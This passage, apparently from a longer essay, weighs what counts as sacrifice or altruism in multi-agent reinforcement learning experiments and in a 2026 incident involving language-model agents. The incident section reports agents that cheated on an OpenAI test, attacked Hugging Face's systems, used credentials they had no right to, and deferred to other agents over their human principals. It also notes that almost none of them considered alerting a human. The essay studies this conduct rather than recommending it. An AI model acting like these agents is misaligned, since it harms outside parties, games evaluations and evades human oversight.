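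The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In tests where a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended far more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. The test doesn't distinguish a model that pursues a grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

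So we have to find out case by case whether reward is an agent's goal. A model that did pursue its group's score might lose nothing it wanted by ending its own run to raise that score. But group rewards don't reliably produce devotion to the group. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a language model trained on collective rewards cooperated less over time where cooperation depended on trust.

Distinguishing an agent's interest from its reward doesn't show that the agent has some other interest to give up. The most obvious candidate is survival, and nothing in Dungeon Escape gives an agent a stake in surviving that could conflict with the team's success. An agent's policy remains after the agent "dies," and the next episode starts with all five agents back in the room. The agents have reason to dodge the pink dragons, but only because they can help the team while alive.

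The evolved parents do have something to lose, because they use food to keep themselves alive when no child is near, and feeding a child competes with that. So do the robots with destinations of their own. If "sacrifice" is to mean more than being removed from play, it seems to require that helping conflict with some pursuit of the agent's own. By that standard, the agent that runs into the dragon is closer to a sacrificed chess queen, which is removed from play but has no pursuit of its own to give up.

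### What each criterion concludes

Behaviorists judge agents by what they do, so they have no reason to use the scoring scheme to decide whether an agent gives anything up. They would look at what the agent pursues when nobody needs help, and whether it stops pursuing that when somebody does. Dungeon Escape offers almost no opportunity to observe this, so an agent's death there is weak evidence of sacrifice and even weaker evidence of morality.

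A functionalist would look for something inside the agent that tracks how its teammates are doing. MA-POCA has something like this during training, when a critic estimates how the whole group will fare and a baseline compares what happened with what the group could have expected if the agent had chosen differently. But the agent that plays the game has only its policy, which takes input from 15 lines of sight in front of it and may have learned only to run at green dragons. One could check whether it still runs at them after the pink dragons have eaten all its teammates, when its death can't help anyone.

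On the motivational criterion, team reward neither gives an agent a good motive nor rules one out, and an agent can have a good motive without giving anything up. A nurse who loves her job and earns a good salary can still act for her patients' sake. So even if the agent in the dungeon gives up nothing, its conduct could in principle be moral. But nothing we know about it suggests that it runs at the dragon for its teammates' sake.

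## What it takes for agents with separate rewards to bear costs for others

A team score makes helping worthwhile because every member gets credit for the result. If each agent scores only for itself, something else has to explain why it would clean a river so that others can eat. The three views also differ on where such help has to come from. It might arise among agents that learn only from their own results, or it might require someone to give them a preference for helping. Researchers call both kinds of help "emergent", which makes it easy to credit agents with more than they have shown.

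Researchers call an agent *selfish* if its reward counts only its own results. Such an agent may still do a lot for others if that raises its reward.

### Selfish agents and profitable cooperation

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents for 40 million steps in Gathering, their apple-collecting game, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a beam hit kept an agent out of play. The trained agents fired their beams often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed a rival for a long time. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. They gave up no reward by doing so, because an agent gains nothing from removing a rival when apples grow back faster than it can eat them.

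In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolf agents hunt a third agent. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. The researchers measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose when they increased the bonus for hunting together or widened that distance. Some wolves met first and then hunted as a pair. Others found the prey and waited for their partner. Waiting also earned them the larger reward, so their apparent consideration could be self-interested.

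Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so the larger networks were better at learning the difficult policy in both games. Giving more weight to future reward made agents defect more readily in both games.

Selfish agents can also fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained five agents in a game called Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points split among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green leads the others to eat more green later, and it gets a share each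 time. Willis and colleagues found that even selfish agents were generally better off with policies that favored green. Agents learned this when the researchers began with one player and gradually added the rest, but not when they started in a group of five, because the benefit arrives many steps later. So when selfish agents fail to cooperate, the reason may be that cooperation was hard to learn.

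### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the research on agents that give up reward to help others uses two games that *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes. In Cleanup, five agents each score 1 for every apple they eat. Waste builds up in a river, and no apples grow once it covers 40% of the water. Each 1,000-step episode begins just past that point, so no agent can eat until one of them clears some of the waste. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent has to leave the orchard to do it.

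In Harvest, agents sacrifice for others by leaving apples uneaten. The chance that an apple grows back at a given step is 5% if there are at least three other apples close by, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. An empty spot with three neighbors therefore takes 20 steps to refill on average, and a spot with one neighbor takes 200. Whoever eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. In both games an agent can also fine another, in which case the agent loses 1 point and its target loses 50.

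Groups of five selfish agents did badly in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). They scored a total of 0 in Cleanup. In Harvest they scored about 400, which is what a group gets if every agent eats as fast as possible.

Group size affects whether selfish agents preserve a shared resource. In a version of Harvest that Willis and colleagues used, two to four selfish agents kept the orchard producing apples, but groups of five or more soon ran out. An agent that eats an apple gets all of it but shares the loss of future apples with everyone else, so its own part of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

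Cleanup looks different with only two players. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022; posted in July 2026 in the format of a 2022 conference) reports ten training runs with selfish pairs. In every run, one agent cleaned the river and the other lived off its work. The reported inequality implies that the poorer agent, presumably the cleaner, got about a sixth of the pair's reward. It would have got nothing if the river had stayed dirty. Selfish agents will therefore do work that mostly benefits others if they can't earn reward any other way.

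### How much of the others' reward is enough

If selfish agents fail, one can ask how much of the others' results must be added to their reward before they cooperate. Willis and colleagues gave each of n agents the reward

sRᵢ + (1 − s) × (the average of the other agents' rewards)

where Rᵢ is the agent's own reward and s is the share it keeps. At s = 1 the agent is selfish, and at s = 1/n it has a team reward. The researchers started with agents trained at s = 1, lowered s in steps, and looked for the highest s at which the group did about as well as it ever would. They call this the game's *self-interest level*.

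With seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in the version of Harvest tested. The group's total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. In Cleanup, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. These figures come from only five training runs per game. Agents that had never learned selfish habits in a group also cooperated at a slightly higher s.

The results are easier to interpret when converted to h, the fraction that measured relatedness in Hamilton's rule. When s is 0.25, an agent keeps a quarter of each apple it eats and gets an eighth of each apple that someone else eats, so h is 1/2. On this scale, Cleanup needed an h between 0.4 and 0.5, and Harvest needed one between about 0.33 and 0.4. Agents had to count one another's apples almost as much as Hamilton's rule counts a full sibling's offspring.

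All the agents in Cleanup had learned to clean while playing alone. In one run, before the researchers lowered s, three of them cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After they lowered s, one of the three cleaned full time and ate nothing. Suppose the other six agents ate 100 apples each at s = 0.25. The cleaner would get a reward of 600/8 = 75, and each of the others would get 25 + 500/8 = 87.5. Although the cleaner gave up all its apples, its reward would be only slightly lower than the others'.

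### Penalties for having more and for having less

Sharing rewards is a blunt way to make agents take an interest in one another. Hughes and colleagues instead borrowed a formula that economists use for people who dislike inequality. In a group of N agents, the reward of agent i becomes

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The first penalty applies when others have more than the agent, and the second when they have less. Suppose four agents have 8 points each and a fifth has none. The fifth agent loses α/4 × 32 = 8α, and each of the others loses β/4 × 8 = 2β. The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which come to penalties of 40 and 0.1. Agents eat at different moments, so the games compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade, and they apply the penalties at every step.

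| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for having more** | Two of the five agents clean steadily, and the group eats well | A small improvement when all five have the penalty |
| **Penalty for having less** | No improvement | A large improvement, even if only one of the five has the penalty |

In Cleanup, agents that have more than the others can shrink the gap by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. In Harvest, an agent that has less than the others can shrink the gap by fining those that overeat, which then learn to eat less. The fines worked but wasted a huge amount of reward.

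The penalties also make learning easier, because eating too much in Harvest does its damage much later, while the penalty comes immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalties worked partly as an early signal of a loss the agents would have suffered anyway.

A smaller experiment tests whether agents will help others when they can't profit from it later. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and the one on the left has all the apples. It can press a button that moves every apple it hasn't yet eaten to the other room. Pressing can only reduce its own total, so a selfish agent has no reason to do it. Agents with the penalty for having more still pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents did. They clearly gave something up, at least in apples. In another version, the agent on the right starts with half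 as many apples as its neighbor and can press a button that destroys the neighbor's. Agents with the penalty for having less did press it, although it gained them no apples, so the preference that saved the orchard in Harvest also produces spite.

The penalty for having more than others is not quite concern for them either. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports that agents in Cleanup stopped eating altogether when this penalty was strong. If no agent eats, none has more than another, so none is penalized. Batson's students could likewise end their own distress by leaving.

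### Altruists who get in one another's way

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how people prefer to divide things between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 45° when an agent gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° when it gets nothing and they get something. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is its own points minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the target and the actual angle. A target of 75° corresponds to the others getting, on average, about 3.7 times as much as the agent.

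The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward, followed by an equality score, which is 1 if all agents get the same reward and 0 if one agent gets everything. This version of Harvest has separate patches of apples.

| Target angle | Cleanup | Harvest |
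|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | −9.9; 0.16 | 587.6; 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1.1; 0.54 | 665.9; 0.97 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 563.8; 0.41 | 1,552.7; 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5; 0.87 | 1,167.9; 0.76 |

The altruistic populations produced plenty of apples but divided them very unequally. An agent with a target of 90° misses that target whenever it eats an apple, so it does best when others eat instead, and every agent it plays with has the same incentive. Most of the altruists ended up serving a few that specialized in taking apples. McKee and colleagues say those few bear the "burden" of being selfish. The mixed populations avoided this inequality, and in Cleanup they also produced more than three times as many points.

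Within the mixed populations, agents with higher targets cleaned more and more often left the last apple in a patch. They also set off for the river while there were still apples in view, before the shortage had reached them. (In a follow-up, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that training against such varied partners sometimes prepares agents better for unfamiliar ones.)

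Another solution is to build in a preference for equality alongside the altruism. For two agents, Wei and colleagues used

U = (αA^ρ + (1 − α)B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where A is the agent's own future reward, B is its partner's, α is the weight on itself, and ρ controls how much equality matters. In Cleanup they set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. Suppose there are 10 points to divide. If ρ were 1, the formula would be a weighted average. Keeping everything would be worth 3, an even split 5, and giving everything away 7, so the agent would do best with nothing. At ρ = 0.2, keeping everything is worth about 0.02, giving everything away about 1.7, and an even split still 5.

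The researchers made the game harder by making half of all cleaning attempts fail. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the new formula, but in only two of ten with the inequality penalties and in none when the agents were selfish or shared a team score. Pairs using the new formula earned about two and a half times the total reward of selfish pairs. However, the Cleanup experiments involved only pairs, which can behave very differently from larger groups, as the selfish agents did.

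### Two kinds of artificial empathy

The formulas so far require agents to receive information about one another's rewards, which people never do. Two recent methods avoid this requirement. Both are inspired by empathy, but by very different notions of it.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, had agents give away part of their own reward. To decide how much to give a partner, an agent estimates how much reward it can expect after what the partner just did, and subtracts what it could have expected if the partner had acted as predicted. Suppose there are four agents, and one of them cleans. Another expects a future reward of 6 after this, but would have expected 3 on average given how it predicted the cleaner would act. Of all the actions the cleaner could have taken, the best would have left it expecting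 6 and the worst 1. The method divides the surplus by that range and by the number of partners, which gives

(6 − 3) / (3 × (6 − 1)) = 0.2

so the agent gives the cleaner a fifth of its reward. If the surplus is negative, it gives nothing.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two gift-giving agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while selfish agents learned to defect. In the four-player game Cleanup, one gift-giving agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but it received the largest gifts. The equality score was 0.802, compared with 0.496 for agents trained on the group's total reward. When Kong and colleagues put a single gift-giving agent among three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to clean. An agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning itself when put in the same position, and got nothing.

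The gift-giving agent is harder to exploit, and it gives far less to a partner that only takes. But the size of a gift depends on how much the partner's action helped the giver, so a partner that went hungry after an unhelpful effort would get nothing. Most people would call this an exchange rather than empathy.

Mohamed and colleagues came closer to the ordinary meaning. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same predictor to what another agent sees and does, to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in formulas like the ones above. If two agents value apples differently, the estimate can be wrong, because it is based on the predicting agent's own rewards.

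One of their tests is Escape Room. With five agents, three have to pull a lever at the same moment, and each loses 1 point for doing so. The door then opens, and each of the other two gets 10 points if it is waiting there, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that received the true rewards. The same three agents pulled the lever every time and never got a turn at the door. Unlike the lone cleaner in a selfish pair, they would have had more points if they had done nothing.

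In Cleanup with five players, the most productive agents received the true rewards and had a simple bonus for how well the others were doing. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest got nothing. Agents that combined estimated rewards with the penalties for inequality each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but their total was about 12% lower. This even split depended on estimating future rewards as well, because an agent that has just cleaned looks poor if only the apples it has already eaten are counted, although more are about to grow for it.

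### Preferences that evolve

The researchers chose the preference in all these experiments, but Wang and colleagues let it evolve. They gave each agent in a population of 50, five of which played at a time, a tiny "reward network". The network took in how much reward each player had recently received, and the researchers added its output to the agent's own points to form its training reward. While the agents learned from this reward, a slower process copied the more successful networks with small random changes. Success was measured as the apples an agent ate minus its fines, so a network that made its agent helpful could spread only if the agent also did well for itself.

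| How agents met | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| At random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better |
| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent | Very good in both games |
| At random | One for all five players, selected on the group's total | Equally good |

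When partners were assigned at random, an agent that had evolved a preference for cleaning produced food for four others that hadn't, and their networks spread instead of its own. To match cooperators with each other, the researchers ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in the last game (or, in Harvest, by how far their score fell below the average) and grouped those with adjacent ranks. Helpful agents then mostly helped other helpful agents. This grouping plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, but it is based on similar behavior instead of shared descent.

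In the shared version, all five players in a game had the same reward network, so none could exploit a partner with a more generous one. Wang and colleagues selected these networks by the group's total reward, but still selected the agents' policies by individual reward. Groups trained this way did about as well as groups trained with the hand-written penalties of Hughes and colleagues. In Cleanup, the successful networks were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find it rewarding when others were rewarded.

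Both methods are reasonable models of how altruism might evolve, but in each case the researchers set up conditions that favored it. Selecting on the group's total reward applies a team score to the agents' preferences instead of their actions. The matching needed an accurate record of who had cooperated, which the researchers supplied.

### What "emergent" covers

When researchers say that cooperation emerged, they may mean that selfish agents found it profitable, as the wolves did, or that an outer process selected a preference for it, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They may also have written the preference into the reward by hand, so that only the behavior emerged. Hughes and colleagues' agents learned without instruction that two of them should clean, but their designers had given them an aversion to having more than the rest. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized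 Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) describes reciprocity as emergent among agents whose social preferences came from their designer. The "kindness" reward of Tennant and colleagues was also written in by hand.

A behaviorist has no objection to any of these origins, since people's kindness has causes too. But agents that cooperate for a reward should stop when the reward does. Wolves that hunt together for the bonus would probably hunt alone without it, so they will rarely show the broad pattern of conduct that the behaviorist looks for. The agents that pull the lever or give away their apples do better by this standard, because they get no points in return. An agent that also destroys its neighbor's apples out of "envy" does worse, however well it protects an orchard.

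For a functionalist, cooperation that raises an agent's own reward doesn't count as moral if the agent tracks its partners only as a means to that reward. Preferences that were selected or written in could count, but only if they leave something in the finished agent that responds to how others are doing. Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe everyone's recent rewards during play, so one could show an agent false figures and see whether it still cleaned the river. Mohamed and colleagues' agents use their estimates of one another's rewards only in training. The finished policy acts on what it observes of the game, and it may have learned when to clean without tracking how others are doing.

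On the motivational criterion, selfish agents that cooperate for profit are like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business. A preference for others' good could meet the criterion whether it came from evolution or a programmer, but most of the preferences in these experiments are for something else. The inequality penalties concern gaps between scores, and the gift rule concerns benefits to the giver. The bonus for how well others are doing is closer to a preference for their good, but like a team score, it doesn't show what the trained agent wants.

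## Why language-model agents gave up their own scores in 2026

Researchers have to infer a small game-playing agent's goals from its rewards and behavior. Language-model agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and in July 2026 some of them wrote about giving up their own test scores for others. This reasoning lets us examine their motives more directly, although the reason an agent writes down isn't necessarily why it acted.

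Many of the agents that made contact during OpenAI's hacking test that month later attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to cheat on the test. The most detailed evidence of their motives comes from Wijk and colleagues, a team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The team spent six days at OpenAI and published its findings in August. It had about 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact. The transcripts include each agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a language model reasons before it acts.

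The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. Verbatim quotations from the agents are better evidence than its summaries and counts.

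### What the agents thought they had to lose

Each agent's task was to extract a piece of data from a program by using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents that communicated were therefore stuck.

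Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent got its answer. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they thought it would fail even if it later solved the task properly.

The agents underestimated their chances of passing. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so any of them could have passed by submitting it. A poisoned agent that wrecked its own run gave up an almost certain pass, but it believed it was giving up very little. Someone who gives away a lottery ticket she thinks is worthless hasn't been generous, even if the ticket wins. The same is true of the agents, so their beliefs about their chances matter more to their motives than their actual chances.

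### The agents that took the risk

The agents ran experiments to find out how the scorer worked, and some of these could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. One kind of experiment produced its result only after that agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so only the other agents could use it. Wijk and colleagues saw a number of agents crash, disable or end their own runs this way.

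Each agent had a limited budget for reasoning and acting. A coordinating agent that directed much of the research appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, and promised to report back. Its transcript ends right after the attempt, and the other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat it. Another agent had permission to run a test only if it accepted "permadeath", a gaming term for a character's irreversible death. It decided to run the test, reasoning that it would probably fail its task anyway and that the team had asked for the test.

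An agent whose name began with EARLY was an unusual recruit because it had a very large budget left. It thought it was poisoned but still worried that ending its run would forfeit its chance. The others told it to sacrifice its run immediately. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators couldn't determine how the experiment turned out.

KAM1196A was more reluctant. It had promised to take part in an experiment but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It added that the result had high value to many and that its own prospects were already reduced, and decided to keep its promise. The investigators did not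 confirm that it carried out the experiment. The other agent appears to have asked it for a deliberately wrong answer instead of the one the agents had worked out, which the scorer would have accepted.

Agent 49903 had come up with the experiments whose results arrive after an agent shuts down, and several agents near the end of their budgets had tried them. When its own turn came, it prepared a more ambitious version but deleted its preparations minutes before submitting. It estimated that the new method would help in fewer than 5% of cases, while the risk to its run might be more than 20%.

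These cases are vivid partly because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most interesting passages. Some agents accepted a serious risk to their own runs, but we do not know how typical they were, because the investigators do not report how many agents received such requests or how many refused.

### The reasons they gave

Wijk and colleagues counted the reasons expressed by a larger group of agents, though for the attack on Hugging Face and not the risky experiments. They had AI agents label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the table leaves out one technical reason.

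| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

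Nearly all of these agents sought something that could improve their own scores. The analysis assigned each agent one main reason, which was understanding the scorer for about 60, finding solutions or records for about 30, and something else, such as helping, for about ten. The label for helping also covers reciprocity, so some of the 21 may have expected help in return. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

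Still, the agents were generous with their work. The investigators noticed no free-riding, in which an agent leaves the general research to others and concentrates on its own task. However, agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks. Most shared their discoveries freely, and explicit trades were rare. One agent that was running out of budget gave its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget left.

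But most of this help required little sacrifice. An agent with an impossible task has little other use for its budget, and a general way of cheating would benefit it too. The lack of free-riding shows that the agents were disposed to cooperate, but is weaker evidence that they would do so if it required a real sacrifice.

### How they treated everyone else

The agents were much less considerate towards people outside the group. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond its instructions, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

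There were exceptions. The investigators describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and reports that some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data. Others rejected particular tactics. One agent wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. Another asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, and a fellow agent that had probably taken part in the break-in itself vetoed the idea as manipulative.

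A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none alerted one. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job. Others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. Some agents raised their concerns with the other agents instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

So general benevolence probably doesn't explain the sacrifices. An agent that cared about others' welfare in general should have cared about the people whose systems it was helping to break into at least as much as about another agent's test score. Whatever moved these agents to help applied much more strongly to other agents than to humans.

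### A habit learned from shared rewards

OpenAI traces the agents' contact with one another to their training. In some of this training, a model can start several subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that agents occasionally found ways to collaborate in training even when this feature was off, and that training then reinforced the behavior. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication became much more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

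OpenAI believes this behavior "started due to generalization from multi-agent training". Such training could explain why agents sought one another out, but not why one would give up its own score, since collaboration usually benefits everyone involved. OpenAI doesn't say whether agents that trained together also shared a reward.

Some commentators suspect that language-model agents gave up their own scores in 2026. Training would favor this if the agents shared a reward and the sacrifice increased it. Suppose five agents each submit an answer, and each receives a reward equal to the number of correct answers, so if three are right, each gets 3. If each agent has a 20% chance of success, the expected reward is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If one agent gives up its own chance to run an experiment that raises the other four agents' chances to 50%, the expected reward is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the agent doubles its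 own expected reward. If each agent were rewarded only for its own answer, the agent that ran the experiment would lose its 20% chance of a reward and gain nothing.

In the July test, each agent's score depended only on its own answer. But an agent can keep a habit after the reward for it has gone, just as a game-playing agent with a frozen policy can go on dying for its team after the scoring changes. OpenAI used shared rewards for its Dota heroes years earlier, so it knows the method, but that doesn't show it used shared rewards here. Ordinary subagents are a poor model for these sacrifices because, if they only report to the agent that started them, they submit no answers of their own and have no score to give up.

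If agents learned self-sacrifice from a summed reward, they should sacrifice more readily when more agents would benefit, and treat their own score as one among many. This fits well with the reasoning of KAM1196A, which weighed the value to many others against its own reduced prospects and wrote that the "expected aggregate" favored sacrifice.

The behavior of 49903 is harder to explain this way. Suppose its experiment had a 5% chance of enabling ten other agents to pass. On average, that would add half a pass to the group's total, and a 20% risk to 49903's own run would subtract only a fifth of one. An agent that counted every score equally should therefore have gone ahead, and far more than ten agents were looking for a way to pass. Its notes don't make clear whether the benefit it had in mind was to itself or to the group. If it meant only itself, it left the others out of the calculation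 altogether. (A learned habit needn't involve any calculation, but then the explanation no longer predicts when agents will refuse.)

### Following orders from other agents

Language models learn to follow instructions, and the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues raise this possibility and add that, according to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If this explanation is right, whether agents give up their scores should depend on whether someone asks them to and how forcefully, even when doing so helps nobody.

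A good deal of evidence suggests that agents gave up their scores because a coordinator or other agents told them to. When KAM1196A first agreed to its experiment, it wrote: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." EARLY went ahead after the other agents told it to. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received at least one assignment traceable to the same coordinator.

Orders could also overcome ethical doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because it might do real harm. Another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The first agent dropped its objection and welcomed the message as authorization, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

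Obedience doesn't explain the first experiments whose results would arrive after an agent shut down, because nobody ordered them. After 49903 described the idea, several agents near the end of their budgets chose to try it. One noted that the information would be no use to itself but would go to a shared pool, and concluded, "Still add." Obedience also doesn't explain why KAM1196A tried to delay or why 49903 withdrew. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was ignoring requests to pause, so the agents didn't obey one another reliably.

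Obedience and shared reward could both be part of the explanation. If training rewards a subagent whenever the agent directing it succeeds, the subagent can earn reward by following orders without understanding their purpose. In that case, shared reward would have taught the subagent to obey. Such an agent might give up its score for others without wanting to benefit them, much as a worker ant serves its colony by responding to scent trails.

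### Having little to lose

The agents may also have given up less than it seems. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with one of the investigators, Cotra explains that taking these risks made more sense for agents with small budgets. An agent that is about to run out of budget on an impossible task, and thinks it is disqualified anyway, gives up almost nothing by ending its run a little early.

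If this explanation is right, agents that still expect to pass should refuse. Agent 49903 refused, and it had a good deal to lose because it thought the scorer would probably accept the answer it already had. EARLY went ahead only after deciding that its own chances were close to zero. The recruiters' strategy also fits, because they looked for agents near the end of their budgets and reminded poisoned ones that they had no score to protect.

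KAM1196A fits this pattern less well. It thought its chances were lower but not gone, and it was plainly reluctant to give up its remaining budget. Of the agents in the record, it comes closest to knowingly accepting a real loss for others.

Having little to lose also can't explain why an agent would help at all. An agent with nothing to lose could just as well do nothing, or keep trying its own task in case it was wrong about being disqualified. Some agents didn't need the group either. One agent with a solvable task got its answer properly, then told the others that it matched the answer their method produced. It gave up very little by helping, but something must still have inclined it to help.

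Another possibility is that there was no sacrifice because the agents, nearly all copies of one model, didn't distinguish between themselves and one another. An agent that ended its run for the group would then be like a person who uses one hand to protect the other. The agents often wrote "we" even when referring only to themselves, which might seem to support this. But EARLY did distinguish its own interest from the group's when deciding what to do, since it contrasted the benefit to the "team" with the loss of "our chance".

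### Imitating human writing

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to continue text written by people, which includes many stories about soldiers who stay behind so that their comrades can escape. When a model is placed in what looks like a group of struggling allies, it may act as a character in such a story would. On this view, a model could give up its own score without ever having been rewarded for sacrifice.

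The agents' language supports this to some extent. They wrote about honoring commitments and described themselves as a collective, and KAM1196A reported an "emotional check" and a feeling in the gut. A reward for correct answers seems unlikely to teach an agent to write about its gut. But the language may show only where the agents got their vocabulary. That source wouldn't rule out moral behavior, since a person can learn about courage from novels and still be brave.

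People write a great deal about whistleblowers and about the gang member who refuses to go through with the robbery. If the agents were imitating human stories in general, they should also have played these roles more often, but almost none even considered alerting a human. Something must have made them more likely to act as loyal comrades than as whistleblowers, perhaps multi-agent training or the example of hundreds of other agents already at work.

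Other companies' models learn from much the same human writing. If that writing were enough to explain the sacrifices, those models should behave similarly in the same situation, even if they have never trained in groups.

The four explanations can work together. In the recorded cases, having little to lose seems to have been the main factor in which agents took the risk, and pressure from other agents often affected when they acted. Neither explains why the agents were ready to help in the first place. Multi-agent training is the most plausible source of that readiness, since OpenAI has evidence that it led agents to collaborate. It is still a guess that this training included a shared reward.

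### Whether the word "altruistic" reveals a motive

Some agents apparently described their actions as altruistic. One planned an experiment whose result it would never see and noted that running it would be altruistic. Another considered whether helping a fellow agent would improve its own score, then decided that helping would be altruistic and that it had plenty of budget.

We can't tell whether the agents themselves used the word. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, and every published passage containing the word is a paraphrase.

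Even if they did, the word may describe only who benefits. "This helps them and not me" can be true of an agent following an order or repeating a habit, so it doesn't establish psychological altruism. McDermott's warning about programmers' labels also applies to an agent's description of its own conduct, because the agent learned the word from people describing themselves.

There are reasons to take the chains of thought seriously, though. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on them, so the agents had less pressure to make them look good. The agents also wrote openly about cheating there, which would be strange if they were trying to appear virtuous, and a search found no sign that they were manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer.

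An agent's stated reason is better evidence of its motive when the reason affects what the agent does. Agent 49903 compared a benefit with a risk, found the risk larger and deleted its preparations. KAM1196A gave reasons on both sides before it decided. In both cases, the reasoning seems to have affected the decision, whereas an agent that calls its act altruistic after settling on it may just be adding a label. But even a careful list of pros and cons could be a rationalization, as it can be when a person writes one.

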